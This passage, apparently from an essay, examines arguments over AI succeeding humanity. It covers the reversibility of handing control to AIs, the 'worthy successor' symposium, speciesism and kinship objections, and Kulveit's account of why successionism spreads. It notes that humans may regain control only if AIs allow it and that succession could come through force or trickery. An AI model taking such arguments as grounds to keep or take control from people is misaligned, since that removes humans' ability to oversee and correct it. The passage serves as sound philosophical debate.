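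Adelstein would prefer an early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. In his interview with Forethought, he also discussed whether people should instead give up the option of taking back control. He points out that human control is dangerous too, since people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. Delay could be terrible for digital minds if humans mistreated them. But people who wait can usually hand over control later, and once they do, they may be able to take it back only if the AIs let them. This is a reason to wait when the benefits are uncertain, unless waiting would cause a catastrophe.

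### The dispute over AI succession

Some people want AI to succeed humanity, even if humans die out. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized a symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor". Vox reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses such views as one way humanity could give up setting its own goals without any AI taking that power by force.

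Defenders of succession argue that species is the wrong moral boundary. If conscious experience is what matters, they say, it should not matter whether a brain or a computer produces it. They see a preference for humans as a prejudice like those that once excluded people of other races from moral concern. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for resisting a future in which digital minds took over.

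Opponents can reply that attachment to one's own kind needs no further justification. A mother doesn't love her children because they are the best available, and she would not let someone replace them with kinder and cleverer ones. People may likewise want humanity to continue without believing that humans are superior to all other possible beings. The Vox reporter similarly thinks that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves however they compare with other beings.

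In *A good exit*, Handfield also argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. But he thinks the impartial reasons will probably favour ending the species at some point, and that our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. Sauchelli is more sceptical about kinship. He thinks it should guide practical choices such as policies only if there is a strong enough reason for it to matter to us.

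This seems too demanding, since few parents could give a reason for favouring their children beyond the fact that they are theirs. But a woman who may leave her house to her children still may not mistreat her neighbour's children to make her own richer. Attachment to humanity can similarly justify wanting our species to survive and govern itself, but not cruelty to conscious AIs. It also need not rule out every change to the species. Vox criticizes forms of humanism that value only people as they are now, because human beings have always changed.

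The point about species is therefore strongest as an argument about whose interests count, and it does not show whose values an AI would carry forward. An elephant's suffering matters, but a world run by elephants would not express human values. If digital minds deserved votes and outvoted us, the result might be fair, but the values behind it would be theirs. In practice, giving every digital mind a vote might also let whoever could afford to make the most copies choose the electorate.

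In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir spreads. His explanation is that people who build AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good, and the belief relieves this tension. One reader objected that a similar explanation could apply to beliefs about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' motives before answering their arguments. Kulveit says he mostly sets aside whether the belief is true.

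He also argues directly that succession would mainly come about through force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future. This underrates the possibility that people would change their minds after an honest debate. Elsewhere, though, he allows that a much wiser humanity might choose some form of handover after careful reflection. He contrasts this with a "handover to moloch". In online discussions of AI, Moloch is a common name for destructive competition that nobody controls. A wiser humanity's decision would have a much better claim to be ours, even if it came suddenly.

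### Three cases compared

The table applies four tests to a person who changes her values through reflection, a person who gradually uploads her mind, and a civilization that hands over to AI under competitive pressure. Authorship here means the people concerned direct the change themselves.

| Test | A person reflecting | A person gradually uploaded | A civilization handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
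| Identity | She remains the same person | She survives if Chalmers is right, but not if she is essentially an organism | Its institutions may survive, but the AIs are not the people they replace |
| Continuity | Her psychology is continuous, though she may lose every original value | Her psychology is continuous if the circuits work as neurons do | Laws and records continue, but training on human writing does not make AIs psychologically continuous with anyone |
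| Endorsement | She approves each step, but perhaps not the whole path | She can approve the whole procedure in advance, since it should preserve her values | Many people may accept steps that they would rather nobody took, and they cannot approve values that the AIs have yet to develop |
| Authorship | She directs the change if she reflects freely | Technicians carry out a change that she chose | Competition, developers and eventually the AIs direct much of the change |
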